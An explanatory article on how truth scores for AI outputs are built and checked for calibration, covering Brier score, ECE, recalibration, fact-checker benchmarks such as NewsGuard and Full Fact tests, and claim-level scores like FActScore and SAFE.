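# Truth scores for AI outputs: how verification, source reliability and confidence are combined, and whether the result is calibrated

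## What a truth score is and what it means for one to be calibrated

A truth score is a number that a person or a program assigns to a claim, an answer or a whole AI model to express how true its statements are. People want such scores because large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write false sentences as fluently as true ones. Software built on a model can act on high-scoring answers and send the rest to a human reviewer, and buyers can use the scores to compare models. Most truth scores use a check against evidence, a rating of the sources or a measure of confidence, and many combine several of these with a formula whose weights somebody chose.

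*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) discusses the statement that François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman, was born in 1492 and received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515. A chatbot's answer could easily include this statement. The statement contains two atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and that someone can check alone. A system can measure three things about the claim that he received the duchy-peerage in 1515.

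- **Support in evidence.** A verifier, which may be a person or a program, looks for documents on the subject and judges whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
- **Source reliability.** This is how often the statements in a source are true, or a rating meant to stand for that frequency. A date from a scholarly genealogy and the same date from an anonymous forum post would differ here.
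- **Confidence.** The chatbot can state that it is 90% sure. A program can also read confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, or put the question ten times and count how often 1515 comes back.

Verification, source reliability and confidence can disagree. A model that learned a wrong date will repeat it ten times out of ten, and a reliable source still contains some errors. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman et al., 2025) presents a software library with more than 30 methods for computing a "truth value". Some use documents and others use only the model's own outputs or internal states, so two truth values for the same sentence may measure different things.

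The meaning of a truth score also depends on whether it applies to a claim, a whole answer or a model. If an answer contains ten claims, each with a 0.9 probability of being true, and errors are independent, the expected share of true claims is 0.9, but the probability that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Both numbers are correct, and either could appear next to the answer as its truth score. Yaldiz and colleagues score long answers claim by claim for this reason. A score for a model averages over many answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found them right 79% of the time overall, but 58.6% of the time on logic problems from the law school admission test. The overall figure would mislead someone judging a single answer to one of those logic problems.

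### What 0.8 can mean

If we read a score of 0.8 as a probability, about 80% of the claims that receive it should turn out to be true, and others can test whether this holds.

A score of 0.8 for a long answer often means that the verifier found support for 80% of its claims, for example eight out of ten. The score can be exactly right even if no single claim has an 80% chance of being true, since eight may be beyond doubt and two plainly false. A reader who picks a claim at random has a 0.8 chance of picking a supported one, but the score doesn't show which claims are supported.

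A truth score can also be a number on a scale with no unit. Some of the methods in *TruthTorchLM* produce values between minus infinity and zero. Min-max normalization can bring these between 0 and 1 by setting the lowest value in a batch to 0 and the highest to 1. With raw values of −12, −4 and −2, the middle claim gets (−4 + 12) / (−2 + 12) = 0.8. If the lowest value had been −6, the same claim would have got 0.5. The library lists this procedure as a calibration method, alongside methods that use labeled outcomes, but rescaling doesn't make a score of 0.8 mean that 80% of such claims are true. A weighted sum of unlike components also has no known relation to how often claims are true until someone compares it with outcomes.

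Confidence that a model states in words often behaves like a rating on a scale, so it should be tested before anyone reads it as a probability. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers to which it gave 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of those to which it gave 100. Every model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20, although a probability should not depend on the scale used to report it.

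Philosophers use fractional truth values in yet another way. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) defines the value as an estimate of how adequately a statement represents the facts, and explicitly not as a degree of confidence. On that view, "he received the title in 1514" is close to the truth, but it counts as false for calibration, which counts how many claims turned out true and so needs a yes or no for each.

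### Calibration, discrimination and two ways to measure error

Let *s* be the score of a claim, and let *y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The scores are calibrated when, for every value *s* that the system gives out,

P(*y* = 1 | score = *s*) = *s*.

Calibration is a property of scores over a population of claims. A single claim cannot show whether scores are calibrated, because it is either true or false. Afrin and Shihab (2026) stress in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that calibration is "local to a distribution", so a verifier can be calibrated on trivia but not on medicine.

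Discrimination is how well a score ranks true claims above false ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Ranking at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A system that gave 0.3 to every true claim and 0.2 to every false one would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated.

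The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome over *n* claims:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected result. If a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true, a report of *s* has an expected penalty of 0.7(1 − *s*)² + 0.3*s*², which is smallest at *s* = 0.7.

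Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. The analyst sorts the claims into bins of similar scores, takes the gap between mean score and share true in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin *b* by the number *n*ᵦ of claims in it:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) · |mean score in *b* − share true in *b*|.

ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low, because it uses absolute values. Subtracting the overall share of outputs that are true from the overall mean score does show this, and a positive result means overconfidence. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine points.

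### One hundred claims

Suppose a system scores 100 claims. It gives 50 of them a score of 0.9, and 35 of those are true. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.6, and 30 of those are true. The 0.6 scores are calibrated, since 60% of those claims are true. Only 70% of the claims scored 0.9 are true, a gap of 0.2 over half of the claims, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the 35 true claims scored 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the 15 false ones 0.81 each. The 30 true claims scored 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the 20 false ones 0.36 each. The total is 24.5, so the Brier score is 24.5 / 100 = 0.245.

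Changing only the label 0.9 to 0.7 lowers ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.225. Replacing every score with 0.65, the overall share of true claims, also gives an ECE of 0.

| Scores given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 for every claim | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated and tells no claim from another. It even beats the original scores on the Brier score. A standard decomposition, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, explains the figures:

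Brier = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability error is the squared gap between each score and the share of claims with that score that are true, averaged over all claims. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share true, so it grows as the scores better separate true claims from false ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share true, and here it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The original scores have a reliability error of 0.02 and a resolution of 0.0025. Relabeling removes the error and leaves the resolution unchanged. Both are zero for the constant score. Because the resolution is only 0.0025, even the relabeled scores do very little to separate true claims from false ones.

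Real systems show the same pattern. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several scores for 10,705 answers by Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that was right 81% of the time. The confidence that the model wrote beside its answer had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57, close to guessing. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations had a much worse ECE, 0.22, but a much better AUROC, 0.88. A user who wanted the accepted answers to be at least 95% accurate could accept 62.1% of all answers by setting a threshold on the classifier's score, but none by setting one on the stated confidence. Nearly all the questions were reading comprehension, and a larger model's stated confidence might be more reliable.

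*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 842 questions, stated confidence had about half the ECE of a score based on agreement among ten repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), but also half the resolution and a worse Brier score. Its ECE was low because it stayed near the overall share of correct answers.

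The Brier score is also ambiguous, because it mixes calibration with everything else that makes a forecast good. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 models by Brier score on 200 four-option questions and treats the ranking as one of calibration. Two models share the best score, 0.103, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is also the most accurate, at 82.7%. If two models are equally well calibrated, the one that gives more correct answers with high confidence gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score. The benchmark is most informative at the bottom of the table, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 expected from picking options at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

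### Recalibrating a score on labeled claims

Miscalibration is the easier fault to repair. One takes a set of verified claims, which are claims that a stated procedure has found true or false, and uses their raw scores to fit a map from old scores to new ones. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes three common maps.

Histogram binning replaces each score by the share of true claims in its bin. The change from 0.9 to 0.7 above was histogram binning. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting map that never decreases, so a higher raw score can never end up below a lower one. Platt scaling is a logistic regression on the log-odds of the score, where logit(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)):

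new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* · logit(*s*) + *b*)).

Fitting it to the hundred claims gives *a* ≈ 0.25 and *b* ≈ 0.31. These values turn 0.9 into 0.7 and leave 0.6 unchanged. They can also be applied to scores that never occurred in the data, so a new claim at 0.8 would get about 0.66. Temperature scaling is the special case with *b* = 0.

The choice of map often matters little. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with either alternative changed ECE by 0.01 to 0.03. The number of labels matters more. A share of 35 out of 50 has a standard error of about 0.065, so the true value behind the new label of 0.7 could plausibly lie between 0.57 and 0.83. The ECE of 0 in the table was also measured on the same claims that set the new label, so checking whether it holds would require fresh claims.

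No such map adds information about which claims are true. Platt scaling with a positive *a* doesn't change the order of the claims, so the AUROC stays the same. When Alves and Vermeersch applied it to their classifier, ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, because the classifier already ranked the claims well. The Brier score for the model's stated confidence stayed at 0.15 after the same scaling.

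### When the claims change

A fitted map describes the claims that went into it. The simplest way for it to go wrong is a change in the share of true claims. Suppose the system from the example moves to a harder subject where only 40% of claims are true instead of 65%, while the scores of true claims, and those of false claims, are spread as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the correction for this case, which moves every score by the same amount in log-odds:

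logit(new) = logit(old) + logit(0.40) − logit(0.65).

A claim scored 0.7 should now get 0.46, and one scored 0.6 should get 0.35. Without the correction, a user who accepts everything above 0.5 would accept claims like these, which are more often false than true.

New topics usually change more than the share. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones. When estimating a person's age at death to within a year, the models stated 34.2% confidence but had a 9.6% chance of being right. On science trivia, nearly all of them were underconfident. A map fitted on the trivia would raise scores, which would worsen the overconfidence on hard questions. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, measured one commercial model, Jev, on 18 text-labeling tasks. Its ECE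 was 0.063 for features of Indian English and 0.538 for empathy in peer-support conversations, where only 38% of its most confident labels were correct.

The overall share of correct answers does not reveal this kind of failure, as Afrin and Shihab prove with a small example. Half the claims score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and on the original topic these scores are calibrated. On a new topic the pattern is reversed, so claims scored 0.75 are true 25% of the time and claims scored 0.25 are true 75% of the time. On each topic, half of all claims are true, but the calibration error rises from 0 on the original topic to 0.5 on the new one.

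Afrin and Shihab's experiments suggest that a few labeled answers from a new topic are more useful than a recalibration fitted on an old one. Eight small language models judged answers in eight domains, from arithmetic to summarization. Platt scaling fitted on one domain and used on another gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration in 34% of 448 transfers. A correction based on the assumption that only the share of true claims had changed made the score worse in 49%. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labeled answers from the new domain made it worse in 9%. Each transfer was tested on only 24 answers, so single results are noisy, but the ranking of the three methods stayed the same when Afrin and Shihab replaced the model that wrote the answers.

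### Why ECE depends on the bins

Most exact scores occur too rarely to have a reliable share of true claims, so the gap between score and share true can't be observed directly. ECE estimates it by grouping scores into bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that a bin can conceal opposite errors. If 40 of the 50 claims at 0.6 in the hundred-claim example were true instead of 30, using a bin for each score would give two gaps of 0.2 and an ECE of 0.20. With one bin from 0.5 to 1, the mean score and the share true would both be 0.75, so ECE would be 0.

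Narrow bins, by contrast, can make ECE too high. If 100 claims have slightly different, perfectly calibrated scores around 0.65 and each claim has its own bin, every bin compares a score near 0.65 with an outcome of 0 or 1, and ECE is about 0.455. The effect is less extreme in practice, but in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier and found that the usual 15 equal-width bins systematically gave a large ECE on samples of 200. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave estimates closer to the true calibration error.

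The number of bins can change the result of a comparison. On the 842 questions in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, stated confidence and a score read from the model's internal states had nearly equal ECEs with 10 bins (0.033 and 0.034), but the gap widened with 15 bins (0.037 and 0.050). Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins by fitting a recalibration map on part of the data and measuring how much it improves the scores on the rest. On average, the result is no larger than the true calibration error. An ECE is hard to interpret without its binning rule and sample size, and it is useful to report the Brier score, which needs no bins, alongside it.

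### What support leaves out

All of these measures require knowing which claims are true. In practice, people often label claims by checking them against documents, which shows only whether the documents support them.

Verification systems use different rules for claims that lack support. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, allows the verdict "refuted" only when the evidence contradicts the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". *CoVer* (2026), a system for claims with conflicting evidence, doesn't count a passage as support if it only quotes a claim or a rumor, and it labels claims that fail this test "refuted". A true statement for which the search found only a rumor would therefore be "insufficient" under *LLMpedia*'s rules but "refuted" under *CoVer*'s.

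Evidence can also be wrong. Wikipedia's table of the dukes of Châtellerault puts the creation of the title 23 years too early, so a verifier that opens the table will refute the correct date. Semnani and colleagues sampled 700 facts from the English Wikipedia and estimate that at least 3.3% of its facts contradict something else in it. In FEVEROUS, a widely used fact-checking dataset, 7.3% of the claims labeled "Supports" could have received the opposite label if the annotators had used another article.

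A true claim can also lack evidence. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check claims in almost 1,500 articles about people. The body of the article did not support 19.3% of the claims in the introduction, and the publicly available cited sources did not support 26.5% of the body claims that were checked. Many articles cite books or paywalled pages that an automatic verifier cannot read, so failing to find support for a claim is only weak evidence that the claim is false. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) notes that its own labels are imperfect too, because a model may have learned something correct that the reference page omits, and because the program that compares claims with the page makes mistakes.

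These errors carry over into any score calibrated on such labels. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.8 to each of 100 claims and the verifier finds support for 80 of them. The score is then perfectly calibrated against the verifier's labels. But if 4 of the 80 supported claims are false because the evidence is wrong, and 10 of the other 20 are true but undocumented, then 86 of the claims are true, and the score is six percentage points too low as a probability of truth.

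## Testing models against fact-checkers' verdicts

Professional fact-checkers publish verdicts on many claims. A researcher can ask a language model to judge the same claims and count how often its verdicts match the fact-checkers'. The share of matches is a truth score for the model, and it can be no more reliable than the fact-checkers' verdicts.

### Nine models and 5,000 claims

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 5,000 claims that 174 fact-checking organizations had judged in 47 languages. The models included small and large, open and closed, and some that reason before they answer. Four prompting strategies imitated how citizens and professional fact-checkers question a chatbot. The test also covered claims newer than the models' training data, which matters because a model may have read the published fact-check of an older claim. More than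 240,000 human annotations served as ground truth.

The larger models were more accurate but less confident than the smaller ones. Qazi and colleagues liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate themselves. They worry that fact-checking organizations with little money, which typically use small models, would get less accurate verdicts stated more confidently. Differences in performance were largest for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South. Newer models have since superseded all nine.

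In the test by Qazi and colleagues, the more accurate models were less confident, so a user who picked the most confident model would tend to pick an inaccurate one. This goes beyond the usual overconfidence of weak models, which can appear even when all models are equally confident. If every model stated 80% confidence, one that was right 60% of the time would be overconfident by 20 points, and one that was right 90% of the time would be underconfident by 10.

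How to repair this depends on what "confidence" measures. If models state a probability with each verdict, researchers can recalibrate each model separately on labeled claims. But confidence in a fact-checking test can also mean how often a model answers "true" or "false" instead of saying that it can't tell. A model that commits to an answer on 60% of claims and is right on 95% of those is cautious, but it isn't underconfident in the calibration sense, because it has stated no probability. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* shows how the choice of measure can change the result. In this 2025 test of six models on questions about 37 programming languages, the weaker models overestimated themselves, while the stronger ones looked underconfident on a relative measure of confidence but not on an absolute one.

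The gap between languages also has several possible causes. Claims circulating in different countries differ in subject, difficulty and how much evidence is online. The supply of fact-checks is also uneven. *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, an earlier test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, drew on a collection of fact-checks in 78 languages from 454 organizations, but eight websites supplied 73% of them and 266 supplied one each. If a language has only one active fact-checker, a low score may reflect that organization's labels and choice of claims as well as the model's command of the language.

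Asking the same questions in every language removes this problem. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 newer models this way. Their accuracy in English ranged from 87.1% to 91.4%, and every model was less accurate in each of 13 other languages, by 3.5 points on average. The loss was about two points in languages such as German, Spanish and Malay, 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. Confidence usually fell by less than accuracy, so the models became more overconfident outside English. The questions did not use claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, so the gap on political rumors could be larger or smaller.

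If a model does worse in Swahili than in English, the same questions are effectively harder for it in Swahili, and confidence may be less reliable at ranking right answers above wrong ones on hard questions in any language. To account for this, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares 16 African languages with English at equal difficulty, measured by how often other models get each question wrong. On AfriMMLU, one of its question sets, confidence that the model stated in words was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages, but not in English. A developer who chose stated confidence because it worked in English would therefore have chosen the worse-calibrated measure for users of those African languages.

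### Full Fact's daily questions

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers far fewer questions but repeats them. For ten weeks, Full Fact's fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day. They compared the answers to 22 questions with their own benchmark answers and annotated them by hand on five criteria. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

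| Criterion | What the annotators looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that fit the evidence, with nothing invented |
| Transparency | Stated uncertainty, good sources, fact kept apart from opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and a warning where knowledge may be stale |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions and no amplified misinformation |

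The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic topics. But they sometimes presented an old figure or policy as current, and several gave a rule that holds in one part of the United Kingdom as if it held in all four nations. The chatbots also attributed claims to sources unevenly, and in a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

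Full Fact's summary of the results reports the five criteria separately and gives no combined score. This makes sense because a sum could count one mistake twice. For example, if a chatbot gives last year's benefit rate as the current one, the answer is both outdated and false. A weighted sum would also reward a chatbot for consistency if it gave the same wrong answer for seventy days. And because consistency is measured across a series of answers, it can't be part of a score for a single answer.

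Seventy daily answers to 22 questions make 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they carry less information than answers to 1,540 different questions. If a chatbot is right on 80% of the questions and never changes an answer, the standard error of the 80% is about 0.085, as it would be for 22 answers, not the 0.01 that the formula gives for 1,540. Repeating the questions does show how much the answers vary from day to day. A chatbot that gets each question right on four days out of five also averages 80%, but its errors can be revealed by asking again, which is impossible when the answers never change.

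### Six verdicts are not six numbers

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, rates claims on a six-level scale: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to predict which of the six labels PolitiFact's staff had chosen (Stanford, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). The models needed curated evidence to do this reliably, even when they could reason and search the web.

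Exact-match scoring penalizes a model equally for answering "False" or "True" to a Pants on Fire claim. Turning the labels into numbers, from 0 for Pants on Fire through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 1 for True, makes it possible to measure how far off the model is. But the even spacing is an assumption, because the scale ranks Half True above Mostly False without fixing how much better it is. The step between Pants on Fire and False is especially doubtful, because PolitiFact reserves Pants on Fire for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. Such a claim needn't be further from the truth than one labelled False.

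The spacing between the labels' values can change which of two chatbots scores higher, even when a more accurate label never gets a lower value. Suppose fact-checkers rate 20 claims from each chatbot. All 20 from chatbot A are Half True, while chatbot B has 11 that are True and 9 that are Pants on Fire. With equal steps of 0.2, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.55. If False and Pants on Fire both get 0, since neither kind of claim is accurate, and the other labels are spaced evenly at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, A's average falls to 0.5 and B moves ahead with the same 0.55.

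A measure that uses only the order of the verdicts avoids this problem. The share of claims rated Half True or better is 100% for A and 55% for B under any spacing. But this share depends on the cutoff. If the minimum is Mostly True, it is 0% for A and 55% for B.

Calibration also requires a cutoff, because it compares scores with true-or-false outcomes. The value 0.6 for Half True isn't a probability, because the fact-checker may be quite certain that the claim is accurate in one part and misleading in another. Suppose that 25 of 100 claims are rated Mostly True or better, 20 Half True and 55 worse, and that a model gives them a mean probability of truth of 0.45. If Half True counts as true, the mean matches the share of true claims exactly. If it counts as false, the model is overconfident by 20 points. Another common choice is to leave out the 20 Half True claims, which makes the share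 25 out of 80, or 31%. A study that pools verdicts from many organizations has to make such choices for each rating scale they use.

### How often fact-checkers agree

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) notes that each fact-checking site defines its own labels, and describes a comparison that merged them into three levels: False, Mixed and True. The amount of agreement found depends heavily on how the labels are merged.

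*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) summarizes three studies of agreement between fact-checkers. Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column. Lelo (2023) compared five Brazilian organizations during the 2022 presidential election. Lee and colleagues (2023), in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site known for checking rumors.

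| Study | Overlapping claims or checks | Same verdict | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | 77 | 49 | 64% |
| Lelo | 142 | 97 | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues, before allowing for scales | 749 | 521 | 70% |
| Lee and colleagues, after allowing for scales | 749 | 748 | 99.9% |

Lee and colleagues' higher figure comes mostly from a different definition of disagreement. The verdicts diverged for 228 of their 749 claims, about the same share as in the other two studies, but only one real conflict remained after Lee and colleagues allowed for differences between the rating scales. Lim's 64% is based on 77 cases and has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so it is compatible with 70%. The choice of organizations may explain some of the remaining difference. Politicians' statements, which the *Post* rates with one to four "Pinocchios", often mix a correct figure with a misleading conclusion,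 whereas many viral rumors are plainly false and easier to agree on.

The 99.9% figure is reassuring for a yes-or-no test, at least on the kind of claim that both Snopes and PolitiFact check. The lower figures apply when a test uses exact labels. A model that matched PolitiFact's labels much more often than other fact-checkers do would have learned how PolitiFact tends to assign labels, as well as the facts.

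High agreement can also arise by chance when most claims are false. If two organizations each rate 80% of claims false and 20% true, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them even if they hand out these verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 90% observed agreement, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. If each organization rated half of the claims false, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% would give a κ of 0.8.

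Most claims are also checked by only one organization, so agreement between fact-checkers can't be measured for them. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 claims from 39 organizations that publish in English, and only 7,327 of these, about 6%, overlapped with a claim that another organization had checked. When several organizations have checked the same claim, researchers usually take a majority vote. Altuncu and colleagues object that this treats all fact-checkers as equally expert, careful and free of political bias. They propose weighting each organization's vote by a credibility score, in which case the verdicts used to test one composite score would depend on another.

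Language models also disagree with one another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) reports that five leading models disagreed on 63% of 1,000 claims when asked to rate them on a five-point scale from True to False. Users had sent the claims to a fact-checking platform run by Lenz, the company Jordanov heads. The 63% figure does not distinguish one-step differences from opposite verdicts. A one-step difference may reflect the same reading of the same evidence, as most of the diverging verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact suggest.

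Errors in fact-checkers' verdicts limit what a test can measure. If 5% of yes-or-no verdicts are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the fact-checkers' errors, scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%.

### Fact-checkers choose doubtful claims

Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody has reason to suspect. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that far more statements are checkable than anyone can check. If one organization finds more false statements by a president than another does, it may simply have checked more statements or chosen different ones.

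This affects any truth score that comes from fact-checkers' files. If 80% of the claims in such a file are false, a program that answers "false" to everything is 80% accurate, although it can't tell one claim from another. Probabilities calibrated on the file also become miscalibrated when applied to everyday text. If 20% of the claims in the file are true but 90% of those in ordinary chatbot answers are, the log-odds correction for the different share of true claims changes a calibrated score of 0.3 to 0.94. Even this correction is doubtful here, because it assumes that true claims in the file resemble those in chatbot answers, and fact-checkers often select true claims that sounded false.

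NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news websites, tests chatbots only on claims it knows to be false. Its latest test with public results appears in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions. On average, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time.

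NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analyzed the premise or the sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. NPR called answers that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures. In one such answer, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Giving half credit for such caveats would raise the score for the same answers.

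Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The objection is correct for anyone who wants to know how often chatbots mislead people overall. Let *q* be the share of everyday questions that touch a false narrative, *r* the failure rate on those, and *e* the failure rate on all others. The overall rate is

*qr* + (1 − *q*)*e*.

With *q* = 0.01, *r* = 0.25 and *e* = 0.05, the overall rate is 5.2%. Halving *r* would lower it only to about 5.1%. NewsGuard and NPR measured *r*, but their test can't be used to estimate *q* or *e*.

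The objection is weaker for comparisons on the same questions. NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a falsehood at all, and the chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results. That result is useful to someone who has come across a piece of propaganda and wants to check it. The chatbots are harder to compare with the AI summaries above search results, because Google showed a summary for all but three questions and Microsoft's Bing for fewer than half, so their failure rates cover different sets of questions.

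Small samples make trends in such rates hard to read. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. If chatbots tend to repeat the same claims, the sample is close to ten observations, and a rate of 28% could have a standard error as large as 14 points. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a rise from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. But NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate at 20% in July 2025, so a comparison that ended one month earlier would have shown almost no change.

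The results also depend on whether non-answers count as failures. The July figure of 20% counts only repeated falsehoods. NewsGuard also publishes a fail rate, which adds the 5% of cases where a chatbot gave no answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had changed their chatbots to answer more prompts and to search the web, which improved some answers but spread more falsehoods in others. If a chatbot starts answering questions it used to refuse and gets half of them wrong, its rate of repeated falsehoods rises and its fail rate falls.

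NewsGuard's published rates usually cover all the chatbots together, so a reader can't use them to score any one chatbot. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says it combines the results because the problem affects the whole industry and individual results would draw undue attention to the worst performer. Each rate also applies only to the language tested. NPR's questions were all in English. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard and found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese.

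Full Fact's tests give very different impressions of chatbots' accuracy depending on the questions. In August 2026, two months before its benchmark report, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in that trial. Neither the trial's questions nor the benchmark's are a random sample of what people ask. To estimate an error rate for ordinary use, fact-checkers would need such a sample and would have to check the unremarkable answers as well as the suspicious ones.

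## The share of supported claims in a long answer: FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Fact-checkers don't have time to check every sentence of ordinary chatbot answers, but a program can check them more roughly. It splits a long answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one and calculates the share that the evidence supports. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore are three scores of this kind. Researchers use them to compare models, and some developers train models to score higher on them.

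### From an answer to a share

The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. A search program retrieves evidence for each claim from a fixed source, such as Wikipedia, or from the web.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

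In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) define a model's FActScore as the average share of supported claims per answer, excluding prompts the model declines to answer. They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They tested biographies against Wikipedia because this combination comes reasonably close to meeting those assumptions.

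Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people written by three systems that are now long obsolete. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and all three systems made more errors toward the end of an answer. The scores also depend heavily on what the denominator includes. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts, and counting these as zero would have lowered its score to 50.0%. Annotators also marked some claims as irrelevant to the prompt. The published shares imply that these claims stayed in the denominator, so an off-topic claim lowered the score even if it was true.

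Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE takes its evidence from Google Search, rewrites vague claims, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and drops those it rates as not worth checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that this last step removed some verifiable claims and that the extraction step produced trivial and overlapping ones. For example, SAFE extracted four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

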